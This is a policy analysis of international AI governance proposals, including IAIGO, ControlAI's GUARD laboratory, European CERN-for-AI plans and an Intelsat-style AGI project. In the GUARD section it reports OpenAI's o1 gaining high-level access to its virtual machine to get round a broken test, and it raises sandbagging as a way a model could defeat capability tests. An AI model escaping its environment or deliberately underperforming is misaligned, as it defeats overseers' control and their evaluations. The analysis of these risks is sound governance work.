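In *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, Christoph (2024) proposes a UN body that would combine a moratorium on unauthorised AGI development with an international research programme. IAIGO would coordinate work by states, companies and universities, and none of its four principal organs is a laboratory. It would open regional research hubs in its second phase, between years two and four. It would also fund a pilot project on alignment at three leading AI laboratories, chosen through open applications, and publish the project's progress in open-access journals.

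Christoph proposes a voting rule, but it doesn't work as written. Countries with advanced AI would receive 100 base votes each, and countries in two lower groups would receive 50 and 25. The first group could earn extra votes for technological contributions, and the second for population. Companies and civil society groups would share another 200. Critical decisions would need two-thirds of all weighted votes, yet no "member or coalition" could exercise more than 40 per cent. If a coalition means any group that votes together, no critical decision could pass. The treaty would need a narrower definition, such as a formal bloc with a common voting policy.

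Training runs above 1,000 petaflop-days would be subject to reporting and monitoring. A petaflop-day is 10^15 operations per second sustained for a day, so the threshold is about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP. This is slightly below TAISC's lower limit and about 1/240 of GPT-4's training compute. Christoph also includes this number among the thresholds that "define AGI development", although the report separately defines AGI by human-level performance across many domains. GPT-4 exceeded the compute threshold without reaching that level of performance.

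### Fixed terms and later protocols

TAISC settles the most in advance. Its restrictions are in the treaty, so a government would know before signing what its companies could still train and what limits the laboratory would face.

A government that signed CIGI's convention would accept only an objective, some principles and a duty to continue discussions. A later safety protocol would establish the laboratory, and the council would set the boundaries of its monopoly. Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe the protocol's four tiers as illustrative and its obligations as possible, and they want further research on monitoring and enforcement. Christoph's report has an appendix called "Model Treaty Text", but it summarizes in prose what a charter should contain and has no articles that a state could sign.

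It makes sense to defer some of this, since the right risk limit in one year may be wrong in the next. But the protocol should include the council's voting rule from the start, because the rule does not depend on technical progress and governments will want to know it before they give the council power over their companies.

The laboratory might come late under the hybrid that Villalobos and Maas recommend, since governments would first take on specific obligations where they already agree. Cass-Beggs and colleagues record that countries at the 2024 Seoul AI summit committed to work on common thresholds for severe AI risks and to launch a network of national safety institutes, neither of which needs a joint laboratory. The CIGI outline offers a way to start sooner, with a core group of states adopting the safety protocol before the rest. Companies outside the group could then keep training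 tier three models unless the group could deny them the necessary chips.

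## GUARD, the research institution in A Narrow Path, 2024

The Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD) is a proposed international laboratory for AI research too advanced for private companies to carry out legally. The campaign group ControlAI proposed it in *A Narrow Path*, its October 2024 plan for policymakers. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's director, had co-written the MAGIC proposal a year earlier. GUARD offers governments a similar bargain, in which companies accept limits while an international laboratory goes beyond them and shares the results. But a separate commission would police the limits, much as in the CIGI outline.

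Miotti explained the plan later that month in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* (2024). He spoke informally, so his description of GUARD is less precise than a treaty article would be.

### The three phases

ControlAI starts from the premise that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than humans, and that building it would therefore risk human extinction.

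In Phase 0, "Safety", countries would immediately pass laws and set up institutions to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years. In Phase 1, "Stability", they would add international institutions so that rogue developers or rivalry between states did not bring down the controls. GUARD belongs to this phase. Phase 2, "Flourishing", would lay the scientific basis for transformative AI under human control. By "transformative AI", Miotti means powerful tools that speed up science and economic growth but fall short of superintelligence.

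Because Phase 0's prohibition on superintelligence applies to "anyone", it would bind GUARD too. The laboratory therefore needs two limits, a lower one for companies and an upper one for itself. Miotti admits that nobody yet knows where the upper limit lies. He would like scientists to find the level of intelligence at which a system could overpower people and set the limit a safety margin below it, as engineers do when they calculate how many cars a bridge can carry. That requires a way to measure intelligence, a problem he compares to measuring temperature before thermometers existed. This science is left to Phase 2, so GUARD's first limits would have to rest on a cruder measure, and Miotti regards compute as the best substitute available.

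### What GUARD would build and share

GUARD would take on some of the riskiest AI development, which Miotti thinks is also potentially the most beneficial. Its researchers would be allowed to go further than companies because they would work under security like that of a national security programme. Once they had proved a result safe, the countries that signed the treaty would receive it and could use it to work on hard scientific problems or automate some kinds of work. GUARD has a capability mandate, since its purpose is to build powerful AI.

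Miotti gives the laboratory two political functions. It would offer governments a joint project, so they would have less reason to race ahead alone and build superintelligence, by accident or on purpose. It would also give countries without a leading AI company a reason to sign the treaty.

The other main institution in his account is the International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The commission would track stocks of computing power, check that countries licensed their developers and enforced the safety rules, and help them monitor one another. This division of labour works only if the commission can inspect GUARD as freely as it inspects a company. Drafters should write that power into the treaty, because members that depended on GUARD for technology would be tempted to treat it leniently.

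Gus Docker, who hosted the interview for the Future of Life Institute, asked whether a country like Nigeria would receive the benefits, given that much of GUARD's work could also do harm. Miotti agreed that this problem would remain even if researchers learned to control AI fully. A successor to AlphaFold that covered most of chemistry and biology would have no aims of its own, but someone could misuse it to help create new pathogens. He therefore suggested that GUARD could publish work that was safe by design and send more sensitive work only to the governments of participating countries.

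The second route conflicts with his own argument against proliferation, that each additional country with access to a dangerous system multiplies the risk. If a hundred governments held the weights of a model that could design pathogens, the weights would be only as secure as the least secure government. GUARD could instead keep the weights and answer members' requests over a network, but Nigeria would then depend on the laboratory's continued goodwill. A promise to share benefits is worth little to such a country unless the treaty specifies who decides on release, on what grounds, and how a member can appeal.

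Miotti's description of GUARD does not go into its budget, staffing or voting rules. CERN's founders needed several treaty articles to settle those matters, and GUARD's members would find them harder to agree on because the laboratory would hold technology that they could not legally develop at home.

### Which safety rules would bind the laboratory

Phase 0 has four safety conditions. The first forbids AI systems from improving other AI systems, and the second forbids systems that can break out of the environment their developers run them in. The third forbids "unbounded" AI, meaning systems whose developers cannot show in advance what the systems will be unable to do. The fourth limits the general intelligence of AI systems, mainly through compute thresholds and licences.

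Miotti illustrated the second condition with OpenAI's security test of its o1 model. A fault in the test environment made the task impossible as set. The model gained high-level access to the virtual machine it was running on, started a new environment and solved the task there. It had escaped one layer of containment but had not left the server. AI agents went much further in the incidents behind the leaders' call of September 2026.

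The third condition explains "proven safe" in more detail than the MAGIC paper did. A developer whose model was trained only on cancer scans, and can output only text, can be fairly confident that it will not hack a computer. The limits of a general-purpose model are harder to establish. Miotti suggests that a developer might guarantee that a model's training data contained no chemistry, but adds that the model must also not have worked out the chemistry from other material. Checking this would require the understanding of AI that he says scientists lack.

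GUARD's founding clause has to establish which of these conditions apply to GUARD. The ban on AI improving AI is the most difficult. If it applies to GUARD, the researchers must do by hand what a company outside the treaty could automate, and they might fall behind that company. An exemption would make GUARD the only legal place to attempt the process ControlAI fears most, in which AI systems improve one another faster than people can follow. Security measures that help prevent theft of the weights would not help the staff understand what the systems were doing.

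### Data-centre caps and breakout time

ControlAI would limit the computing power of each data centre as well as the size of each training run. Miotti borrows the term "breakout time" from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a state would need to make enough material for a bomb. For AI, it means the time a violator would need to complete an illegal training run.

Suppose a treaty bans runs above 10^27 FLOP and limits each data centre to 10^19 operations a second, roughly the output of 10,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier. (Both limits are invented.) An illegal run would take at least 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, which should give inspectors plenty of time to find it. If the operator smuggled in enough chips to increase capacity fivefold, the run would take less than eight months.

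Five legal data centres working together could achieve the same thing. Miotti replies that training across distant sites is inefficient because data travels between them much more slowly than between neighbouring chips. He would rely on monitoring and sanctions to address the remaining risk. Still, the breakout calculation holds only if inspectors count the chips across a whole country and GUARD's own data centre, which would presumably exceed the cap, is secure against seizure by its host government.

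As quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the summary of *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI would call on the compute provider or the developer to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. One reader objected that these companies might hesitate because a shutdown would cost them a good deal. The reader suggested giving the regulator the shutdown switch and letting companies sue if it was used needlessly, then concluded that ControlAI probably intended something similar once chips had suitable controls built in. In a treaty laboratory, the commission would naturally hold this switch.

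### Why 20 years

In 2024, ControlAI expected superintelligence within three to 15 years. The lower figure draws on a forecast by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The upper figure allows for slower gains from larger training runs, with continued progress from better algorithms.

Miotti defends the 20-year ban partly by calling the number a "forcing function" that makes the drafters ask whether all their measures together would hold for that long. With a vaguer aim, they could accept any measure that seemed to help a little. He also thinks governments could build the institutions, reach a global agreement and lay the foundations of the new science in less than 20 years if they hurried. But large projects usually overrun, and he thinks this deadline must not be missed.

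These are good reasons for a long ban, but not for 20 years specifically, and Miotti doesn't claim they are. A treaty would also need to cover what happens after 20 years. ControlAI wants "at least" 20 years, so the ban should presumably continue until members agree that the scientific work is finished. If it expired automatically, states might spend the last few years preparing to race.

Compute limits will also weaken over such a long period. Assuming, for easy arithmetic, that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every two years, developers would need about a thousandth as much after 20 years. Another LessWrong reader considered this the plan's main weakness, since monitoring large data centres does little to stop people finding better algorithms.

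Miotti's answer is a second trigger based on ability. Governments would give AI systems the same tasks as human remote workers and treat any system that outperformed the workers as having crossed a compute threshold, however little compute its developer had used. This improves on a FLOP figure alone, but it would detect a breakthrough only after someone had built the system. A model could also defeat the test by sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its true ability. According to a reviewer, Giftson T (2025) raised this problem with the plan in *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems*.

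The test is also hard to reconcile with Miotti's assurance that the ban would leave most of AI's benefits intact. He expects AI to automate the vast majority of labour even without superintelligence. A system that could do that would surely outperform remote workers. The two positions are compatible if many narrow systems automate the work, or if passing the test only means that a developer needs a licence.

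### Whether every country gains

Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that "global security is national security". He argues that no country or company can win a race to superintelligence, because the only winner would be the superintelligence itself. He thinks states that refuse to co-operate will eventually try to stop one another by force, which between nuclear powers means nuclear war.

The argument depends on what governments believe. If they all expect an uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone, none gains by cheating, and each mainly needs assurance that the others have stopped. But a government that thinks it can control superintelligence would most like to build it while its rivals keep to the treaty, and its rivals, knowing this, have reason to cheat first. Inspections help in both cases, but in the second they have to be good enough to catch a state determined to cheat.

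Miotti's precedents are the IAEA, the Biological Weapons Convention and the bans on human cloning. They show that rival powers can agree to restrain a technology, but they are weaker evidence that states will keep their word. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining it. Miotti acknowledges that some states have defected. The cloning bans are also a limited precedent because no companies had invested tens of billions of dollars in human cloning when governments moved to ban it.

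GUARD gives governments that doubt the danger the positive reason to join, but it belongs to Phase 1. The reviewer of Giftson T's entry also noted the entry's criticism that states have too little incentive to join the treaty system as Phase 0 describes it. Countries would have to accept the restrictions before they received anything from GUARD. Poorer states in particular might want a date for the first transfer of technology, or a right to leave if it never came.

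### Independent regulators and China

*Local Detours on a Narrow Path* uses China as a test case and argues that the plan assumes a political system China does not have. ControlAI wants national AI regulators to have "adequate independence from political decision-making". These regulators would run the licensing system, enforce the bans and decide whether a developer's safety case was valid, and they could shut down a training run or an entire project. In China, where the Communist Party stands above ministries and courts, a regulator could hardly stop a project that the leadership wanted.

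The objection is strong against this part of the plan, and it applies in a milder form elsewhere, since an American president can also put pressure on an agency. It is weaker against international inspection. Miotti generally answers questions about agreement between Washington and Beijing by proposing to verify what states do, if necessary without trusting them at all. The IAEA inspects nuclear material in countries with very different political systems. An AI treaty could likewise judge a member by its chip records and by what inspectors find in its data centres, without having to determine how independent its regulator is.

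A GUARD treaty could copy CERN's ban on staff taking instructions from governments. But the ban would be difficult to enforce when a government expected researchers to report back and their families and future careers were in its country. GUARD's secrets would also be worth far more than CERN's.

### The ban on AI improving AI

In the discussion of *A Narrow Path*, one reader thought that the ban on AI improving AI would be either too unpopular to introduce or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that the rule covers only "found systems", which developers obtain through mathematical optimisation, and exempts software that people write by hand. It said that found systems are a very small part of all AI activity. Another reader pointed out that nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, are found systems, so the rule was still onerous.

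The second reader is right about the definition, but the rule restricts a particular use of such systems, not the systems themselves. A lawyer could still draft letters with ChatGPT. Miotti explained that it would clearly be a violation if GPT-4 helped considerably with developing GPT-5. A company could use AI to transcribe its engineers' meetings, and Nvidia could use it to design chips, although better chips also speed up AI development.

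The burden would therefore fall mainly on AI developers, and it would be much heavier now than in 2024. Miotti noted then that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their models to speed up their engineers' work. Today AI writes most of the leading companies' code. The ban would probably also affect the common practice of training one model on text generated by another. Miotti would leave borderline cases to the courts, but judges would first need a definition of "considerably", such as a maximum share of AI-written code or a measured gain in research speed.

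### Selling shares and subscriptions

A third proposal in the LessWrong discussion was for GUARD to earn money as companies do, by selling stock and subscriptions to its models. The reader who proposed this hoped it would gain the industry's support, make GUARD more productive and shorten the dangerous period of the arms race. ControlAI did not reply to the suggestion there.

GUARD would need a great deal of money. ControlAI's introduction to the plan put the cost of creating superintelligence at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, although a reader who checked its claims found no source for the estimate. Even a laboratory that stopped well short of superintelligence could strain a budget funded by national contributions.

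Subscriptions would suit the plan better than shares. They would let GUARD earn revenue while keeping its weights and monitoring how customers used its models, though members would have to agree on how much each would receive free of charge. Shareholders would press for early release, and an international laboratory should avoid that commercial pressure. Faster sales would not shorten the 20-year ban, which is meant to give scientists and governments time.

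### ControlAI's demands in 2026

In June 2026 Miotti called for an international treaty to ban superintelligence, which is the aim of Phase 0. An undated ControlAI brief for national governments adds detail on domestic law, proposing three tiers of licence. Developers would need the first to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold is ten times MAGIC's suggested cap, but it marks where a company must apply for permission, so it is not the boundary between companies and GUARD.

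Governments could adopt the ban and the licences without founding a laboratory. They would avoid the disputes over GUARD's votes, site and secrets, but they would need another way to reward countries that gave up the right to build the most powerful AI.

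## CERN-for-AI plans in Europe and beyond

European plans for a "CERN for AI" would found a large public laboratory but let private companies keep building frontier models, so the laboratory would have to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for staff, chips and customers. ControlAI's latest demands, by contrast, call for a ban but not a laboratory.

### From a newspaper column to the Commission

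The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an international AI project modeled on CERN in a 2017 New York Times column. European research networks soon took up the comparison, above all CLAIRE, a confederation of AI laboratories that began in 2018 and wanted a central hub with shared facilities. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki criticize earlier proposals for focusing too narrowly on the use of AI in science.

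On 18 July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, then seeking a second term as President of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council where, she wrote, Europe could "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". Her description could fit a shared computing facility, a frontier developer or a safety laboratory.

By February 2025 computing had become the main focus. Von der Leyen announced €20 billion of EU funding for a partnership called InvestAI, part of a €200 billion total from the EU, industry and others, but gave few details. Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025) reports some of the reactions. Kimmo Koski, head of the Finnish computing centre CSC, thought the EU should make better use of EuroHPC, its existing supercomputing partnership. Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, called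 the sum "very promising".

Reddel and his colleagues published the most detailed plan so far in two parts. *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024) estimated the computing power the laboratory would need and its cost. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, January 2025) described how it would be organised. Together they set out boards, a budget and a recommended legal basis, but they include no treaty articles for states to sign.

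### A mandate to build

The laboratory's proposed mission is "to pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and to speed up applications that benefit society. This is a mandate to build capabilities, since Petropoulos and colleagues want an institution that could one day push the most advanced systems further, even if it does not do so at first. They also want it to strengthen Europe's economy and security from the start.

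It would run four kinds of programme. Foundational programmes would study how models work internally and look for designs with mathematical guarantees. Scaling programmes would turn the promising results into large models. Applied programmes would use those models for tasks such as running power grids, and hardware programmes would develop more efficient or more secure chips.

At least 25 per cent of spending on compute and staff would go to foundational work, because managers might otherwise favour quick results. An auditor could check compliance with this rule, but not with MAGIC's promise to build "as safely as possible". But the foundational category also includes work on better reasoning, which makes models more capable as well as more reliable. A laboratory could therefore meet the quota without doing much safety research, unless the clause defined the category more narrowly.

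The plan has no equivalent of CERN's ban on military work. Juijn and colleagues list automated cyber defence and intelligence gathering among the programmes that might need secrecy, so the founders would have to decide which defence work to allow.

### An EU body with non-EU founders

The Centre for Future Generations asked The Good Lobby, a non-profit organisation, to compare the legal models of six institutions, including CERN and Euratom. The Good Lobby recommended a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU research body provided for by Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A Joint Undertaking can combine public and private money, sell products, set its own conditions of employment and admit countries outside the EU. EuroHPC is a Joint Undertaking and was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it, while Petropoulos and colleagues expect a new intergovernmental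 organisation to take years to set up.

The founding clause would therefore be an EU regulation. The Commission would propose it and the member states' ministers would adopt it in the Council, so no national parliament would have to ratify a treaty. The drawback for non-EU founders is that the Council could later amend the regulation without their consent, whereas amending CERN's convention requires written acceptance from every member. Britain or Canada would be wise to ask for a separate agreement protecting its votes and access.

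Petropoulos and colleagues name the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada as the three founders from outside the European Economic Area, but not the United States or China. All three founders have strong AI research, could contribute money and already take part in EU research programmes.

Full members would pay substantially more, vote, and have access to the most sensitive work. Partial members would have access only to lower-security research and cloud-based products. Admission might also depend on democracy, human rights and the rule of law, with stricter standards for full members. An existing member would act as "champion" for each applicant and handle the first talks.

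Each state would send one political representative to a governing board, and the Commission might hold an extra seat to break ties. Each country's voting power would depend partly on how much it had invested. Changing strategy could require one supermajority among all full members and another among the founders, who would still have to negotiate the percentages. The other members would also have to approve each state's representative by supermajority, which few governments would willingly accept.

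The board would appoint the Executive Director and approve major decisions on scaling up or releasing models, but would not handle daily management. Two panels of independent experts would advise it. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on larger models and releases, and would audit the laboratory's safety rules. Neither panel could veto a release. Governments that had paid for the model and wanted a return would make the final decision, so a treaty should at least require them to publish their reasons for overruling the experts.

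Members that passed on technology without permission could lose their votes, access or, in the worst case, membership. The blueprint has no procedure for recovering model weights from a country that leaves or from its companies.

### How a research programme would run

The research structure comes mainly from ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, which gives individual programme directors a good deal of money and freedom. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, is a recent civilian version.

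A programme would begin with an open call or a problem the laboratory had chosen. The prospective director would spend three months refining the plan with a panel of outside experts, who would then recommend whether to approve it. Approved programmes would run for five to seven years, with reviews at agreed milestones. The selectors would look for large potential gains and accept a high failure rate. Petropoulos and colleagues would still count the portfolio a success if only about a tenth of programmes met their goals.

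Most open research would take place at universities and companies across Europe, under a director who awarded grants and co-ordinated the partners. Permanent teams inside the laboratory would handle sensitive work and work such as training very large models. This arrangement would spread money among more member countries while keeping the main machines together. A group of "systems engineers" would look for practical uses and connect the programmes. DARPA spent 7 to 9 per cent of its research budget on such staff in 2017.

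### Two hundred thousand superchips

Juijn and colleagues thought the laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, each containing two AI chips, to compete with leading companies by 2026. The laboratory would house them on no more than five campuses, to avoid training across distant sites. Its researchers would work at a single separate hub in a city that could attract them.

The estimate covers three years and 3,000 staff, at an average cost of €500,000 a year each.

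| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---:|
| GB200 units | €13 billion |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion |
| Staff | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Maintenance and other operations | €1 billion |
| **Total** | **€31.5 billion** |

Two of these entries do not quite match the assumptions behind them. To cover connections, Juijn and colleagues add 43 per cent to the price of the chips, which comes to €5.6 billion. At their electricity price of €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, a 470-megawatt load would cost about €0.9 billion over three years. The differences cancel out, so the total is unaffected.

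There is no year-by-year budget. An even split of roughly €10.5 billion a year would be misleading because most of the money pays for equipment that must be in place before large training runs can start. Once the laboratory was running, staff, energy and operations would cost about €2.3 billion a year. Petropoulos and colleagues give AI chips an average life of four years, so replacing them at the same price would add €3.25 billion a year, bringing the total to more than €5.5 billion a year without any growth. They recommend long-term commitments like those of CERN's members, and a founding clause would need to include them because the initial sum cannot sustain the laboratory for long. These figures do not show whether machines of this size would reach the frontier of 2026.

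Governments would supply most of the initial money, through the EU budget and national contributions. Juijn and colleagues recognise that this would be hard, because Horizon Europe, the EU's whole research programme, has about €95 billion for seven years. They suggest that member states could borrow jointly, provided the laboratory can earn enough to repay the debt.

Staffing may be even harder. The European Court of Auditors found that EuroHPC recruited only 21 people in 2023, bringing its total to 36. EuroHPC blamed its small administrative staff and a shortage of specialists. Petropoulos and colleagues also blame restrictive hiring conditions and unclear governance, and propose writing wider powers over pay and recruitment into the laboratory's rules.

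### Security and release of models

Juijn and colleagues base the laboratory's security on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 5 might stop the most determined operations of the most capable states. Most of the laboratory would work at levels 1 and 2, where outside partners could take part fairly freely. Dangerous models, sensitive algorithms and some defence work would be protected at level 3 or 4.

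Juijn and colleagues expect attackers with budgets of roughly $1 million to $10 million, which seems low. A government that wanted the results of a €30 billion project could spend far more than $10 million on stealing them and still save money, and security level 4 would stop only its routine operations. They allow for level 5 as the models become more valuable, but buildings, networks and staff vetting are difficult to change afterwards. A treaty should require level 5 before the laboratory trains any model valuable enough to need it.

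Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the laboratory release models in three ways, depending on how dangerous each model is. It would publish the weights of models safe enough for anyone to have and sell qualified companies licences to the weights of riskier ones. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and run them on customers' behalf.

The licences are the weak point, because each licence would create another copy of a model too risky to publish. Like GUARD, the laboratory could serve such models over a network instead, but it would then need its own product staff earlier than planned.

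Private firms would have only an advisory role in governing the laboratory. They could build its data centres, rent spare computing power, or help pay for a programme in return for part of the intellectual property. A unit called RAID would collect reports of AI dangers from companies and pass them to governments. It would be independent of regulators, so that companies would have less reason to hide dangers.

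The blueprint contains no dated launch schedule. The only guide to timing is the ten months the EU took to set up EuroHPC as an organisation. EuroHPC did not open its first supercomputer until 2021, more than three years after the Commission's proposal.

### Clauses for a laboratory with rivals

The European laboratory does not need the clauses that would enforce MAGIC's monopoly, such as a compute threshold and export controls, so its founders could open it on time without agreeing on a FLOP limit.

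A treaty for the European laboratory would also need clauses that matter much less to a monopoly like MAGIC. Researchers who want to train frontier models could do so only at MAGIC, whereas the European laboratory would have to match company salaries to recruit them. It would need authority to buy chips quickly, and rules on who owns a discovery when a company has paid for part of the programme. Conflicts of interest would be common, since the same firm might sell the laboratory data-centre space, license its models and compete with it for customers.

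Halting a dangerous project would also achieve less at the European laboratory than at MAGIC. If MAGIC halted one, the ban would prevent companies from continuing it. The European laboratory should also have a rule for halting dangerous projects, but a rival might carry on with a similar project the next day, so the rule would protect the public only from the laboratory's own models. To reduce the danger from other developers' models, the laboratory would have to produce safety methods that companies wanted to use, or the EU would have to require those methods by law.

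### What the EU has set up

The EU has divided the idea among several projects. One, RAISE (the Resource for AI Science in Europe), succeeds von der Leyen's research council. The Centre for Future Generations told the Commission that RAISE could become the research hub of its CERN for AI if properly designed. So far RAISE is much looser than that. In *Cross-disciplinary reuse of BioImage.IO AI models in Galaxy*, Chiang Jurado (2026) describes an initiative to connect computing, data, funding, training and researchers that is strongly focused for now on finding out what researchers need.

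The Commission launched the RAISE Hub, a website for this community, at a summit in Dublin on 15 October 2026. The hub's registry of good practice includes a service that lets scientists run existing image-analysis models without their own computers. RAISE has a working group on trustworthy AI, but RAISE's *Open Science & Trustworthy AI* defines the subject as openness, integrity and reproducibility in research that uses AI. The blueprint's foundational programmes would instead study the AI systems themselves.

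Breizh-Info's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports initial funding of €107 million, rising to more than €3 billion a year by 2028. The second figure should be treated with caution, because the Commission has used a similar one for all of Horizon Europe's spending on AI. Companies and foundations have also promised in-kind support, such as computing capacity, models and software licences. According to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026), Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind are among the first to pledge.

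A separate programme covers the machines. It will fund "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running AI. On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited consortia to bid for up to seven gigafactories. The target for operation is mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). The Commission hopes to raise more than €10 billion of public money and another €20 billion from private investors, as Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports.

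That is almost exactly the blueprint's budget, but it would fund a different kind of institution. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that private consortia will build and run the sites and must raise the money first. The EU and participating states promise to buy computing time once a site is working. The EU's share cannot exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the computing infrastructure, and the states must at least match it. For equipment worth €4 billion, the EU could promise up to €680 million.

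The EU has committed only €1 billion to the first phase, or about €143 million for each of seven sites. Another €4 billion depends on the EU's post-2027 budget. Large American cloud companies may be among the main early customers, and some of the services they run there may fall outside the sites' sovereignty rules. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the chips also remain American. The blueprint, however, would also have used Nvidia chips.

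The new European Future AI Initiative is closer to a laboratory because it is meant to work on frontier models. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as a public-private venture with more than €1 billion in initial funding, expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

| Item | Blueprint | RAISE | Gigafactories | European Future AI Initiative |
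|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Build trustworthy general-purpose AI | Help scientists use AI | Supply computing power | Work on frontier models |
| Legal form | Joint Undertaking | Commission initiative | Private consortia under EU contracts | Planned consortium under EU law |
| Members or users | EU and EEA states, UK, Switzerland, Canada | Researchers across Europe | Customers worldwide | Seven states and the Commission at launch |
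| Compute | 200,000 GB200 units on up to five campuses | Existing resources and pledges in kind | Up to seven new sites | No published figure comparable to the blueprint's |
| Money | €31.5 billion over three years | €107 million to start | About €30 billion hoped for; €1 billion of EU money committed | Over €1 billion to start |
| Status in December 2026 | Proposal | Hub open | Selection under way | Operations expected in 2027 |

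The new initiative's first €1 billion would cover about five months of the blueprint's staff, energy and operating costs, with nothing left for chips. The initiative could train competitive models only with much more money or cheap access to computers owned by others. A gigafactory might provide that access, since public authorities will own a share of its computing time. The EU would then have most of the blueprint's parts, but no single board would control the research, the computers and the release of models.

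Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* protests against giving such projects CERN's name and calls for one pan-European research centre. The complaint is fair about RAISE and the gigafactories. Still, separate projects have one advantage over a €30 billion institution, which is that governments can find out which of them work before committing the rest of the money.

### Versions with worldwide membership

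Rufo Guerreschi, an Italian campaigner for global AI governance, has proposed a Global Public Benefit AI Lab, a joint venture of states and technology companies that would lead the world, or share the lead, in AI that people can control. A diverse group of states would start an open treaty process, so countries that are not close European partners could help write the rules. This would give the laboratory a better claim to act for humanity, but rival governments would be members from the start. The blueprint's laboratory would protect its secrets partly by excluding such governments, so Guerreschi's would need much stronger internal barriers.

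Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, commented on the European blueprint and has his own proposal for a CERN for AI. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he acknowledges that his definition leaves open the goals, the countries involved, what companies and governments would gain by joining, the legal status, and how decisions would be made. It also leaves open whether to start afresh or build on the existing industry, which is an especially hard choice for a global laboratory because the industry is concentrated in two of the likely members.

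### The objection from particle physics

CERN had no commercial rivals when it was founded, whereas an AI laboratory would compete with some of the world's richest companies. CERN can also publish almost everything it finds, but an AI laboratory's results could help someone attack a hospital's computers or make a pathogen. Chatham House, the British policy institute, describes CERN's main function as supplying equipment too expensive for others to build. AI companies already have such equipment, and Europe's plans assume that they will keep buying more.

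Petropoulos and colleagues accept that the research structure "cannot be a copy-paste" of CERN's. They keep CERN's pooling of money and talent, take their approach to managing research from ARPA, and add the security tiers because some results will be dangerous. They argue that Europe should not try to beat American companies by using the same methods. Companies tend to copy one another and avoid approaches that may fail, which leaves room for a public laboratory to try several neglected approaches at once. They also cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that did well with relatively modest resources.

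The security tiers are a reasonable answer to the danger if the founders raise the upper tier. The answer on competition is less convincing. Juijn and colleagues want 200,000 superchips because they expect any successful approach to need enormous computing power before it can compete, so the laboratory would have to spend on the scale of a frontier company while taking risks that such companies avoid.

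A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that, without a pause elsewhere, such a laboratory would remain two or three generations behind. At Davos in January 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if every other company agreed to one, and he replied "I think so". *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) also quotes his old hope that scientists would collaborate as AGI came close. The European plan includes no way to bring about such a pause.

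A lag of two generations would ruin the plan to sell models but might do less harm to the science. A method for detecting deception in an older model could still help the leading companies if it also worked on their newer ones. The blueprint aims for both commercial success and better science, but a laboratory short of money would have to choose between them, and only the 25 per cent rule would protect the science.

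## Intelsat for AGI: a plain-English treaty outline, 2026

Intelsat for AGI is a proposed international organisation in which the United States and eight allies would build AGI together. The research organisation Forethought set out the plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note published on 26 January. The European blueprint left the United States out, so its laboratory would have had to compete with American companies. Here, the United States would hold a majority of the votes and accept limits on a few major decisions. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the plan would be more feasible and less bureaucratic if allies had a say on those decisions and the United States ran everything else day to day.

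An appendix to the note contains a "draft treaty text" in plain English, made up of headings and short lists. It differs from the body of the note on several points, including most of the checks on American power.

### The satellite organisation behind the name

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it through interim agreements in 1964. Members invested capital, earned a return on it and paid for the services they used. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had created for the purpose, managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

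Members received votes according to their expected use of the network. The founders estimated this from international telephone traffic, which gave the United States about 60 per cent of the votes. Newcomers could take no more than 17 per cent between them, so the American share would always stay above half.

The allies' protection was in Article V of the interim treaty, reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The governing committee had to try for unanimity. If it failed, a simple majority could settle most questions, but fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the type of satellite, needed 12.5 more votes (out of 100) than the largest member held. For some of these, the margin fell to 8.5 after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 votes,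 so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it forever. In practice, the committee made most decisions unanimously.

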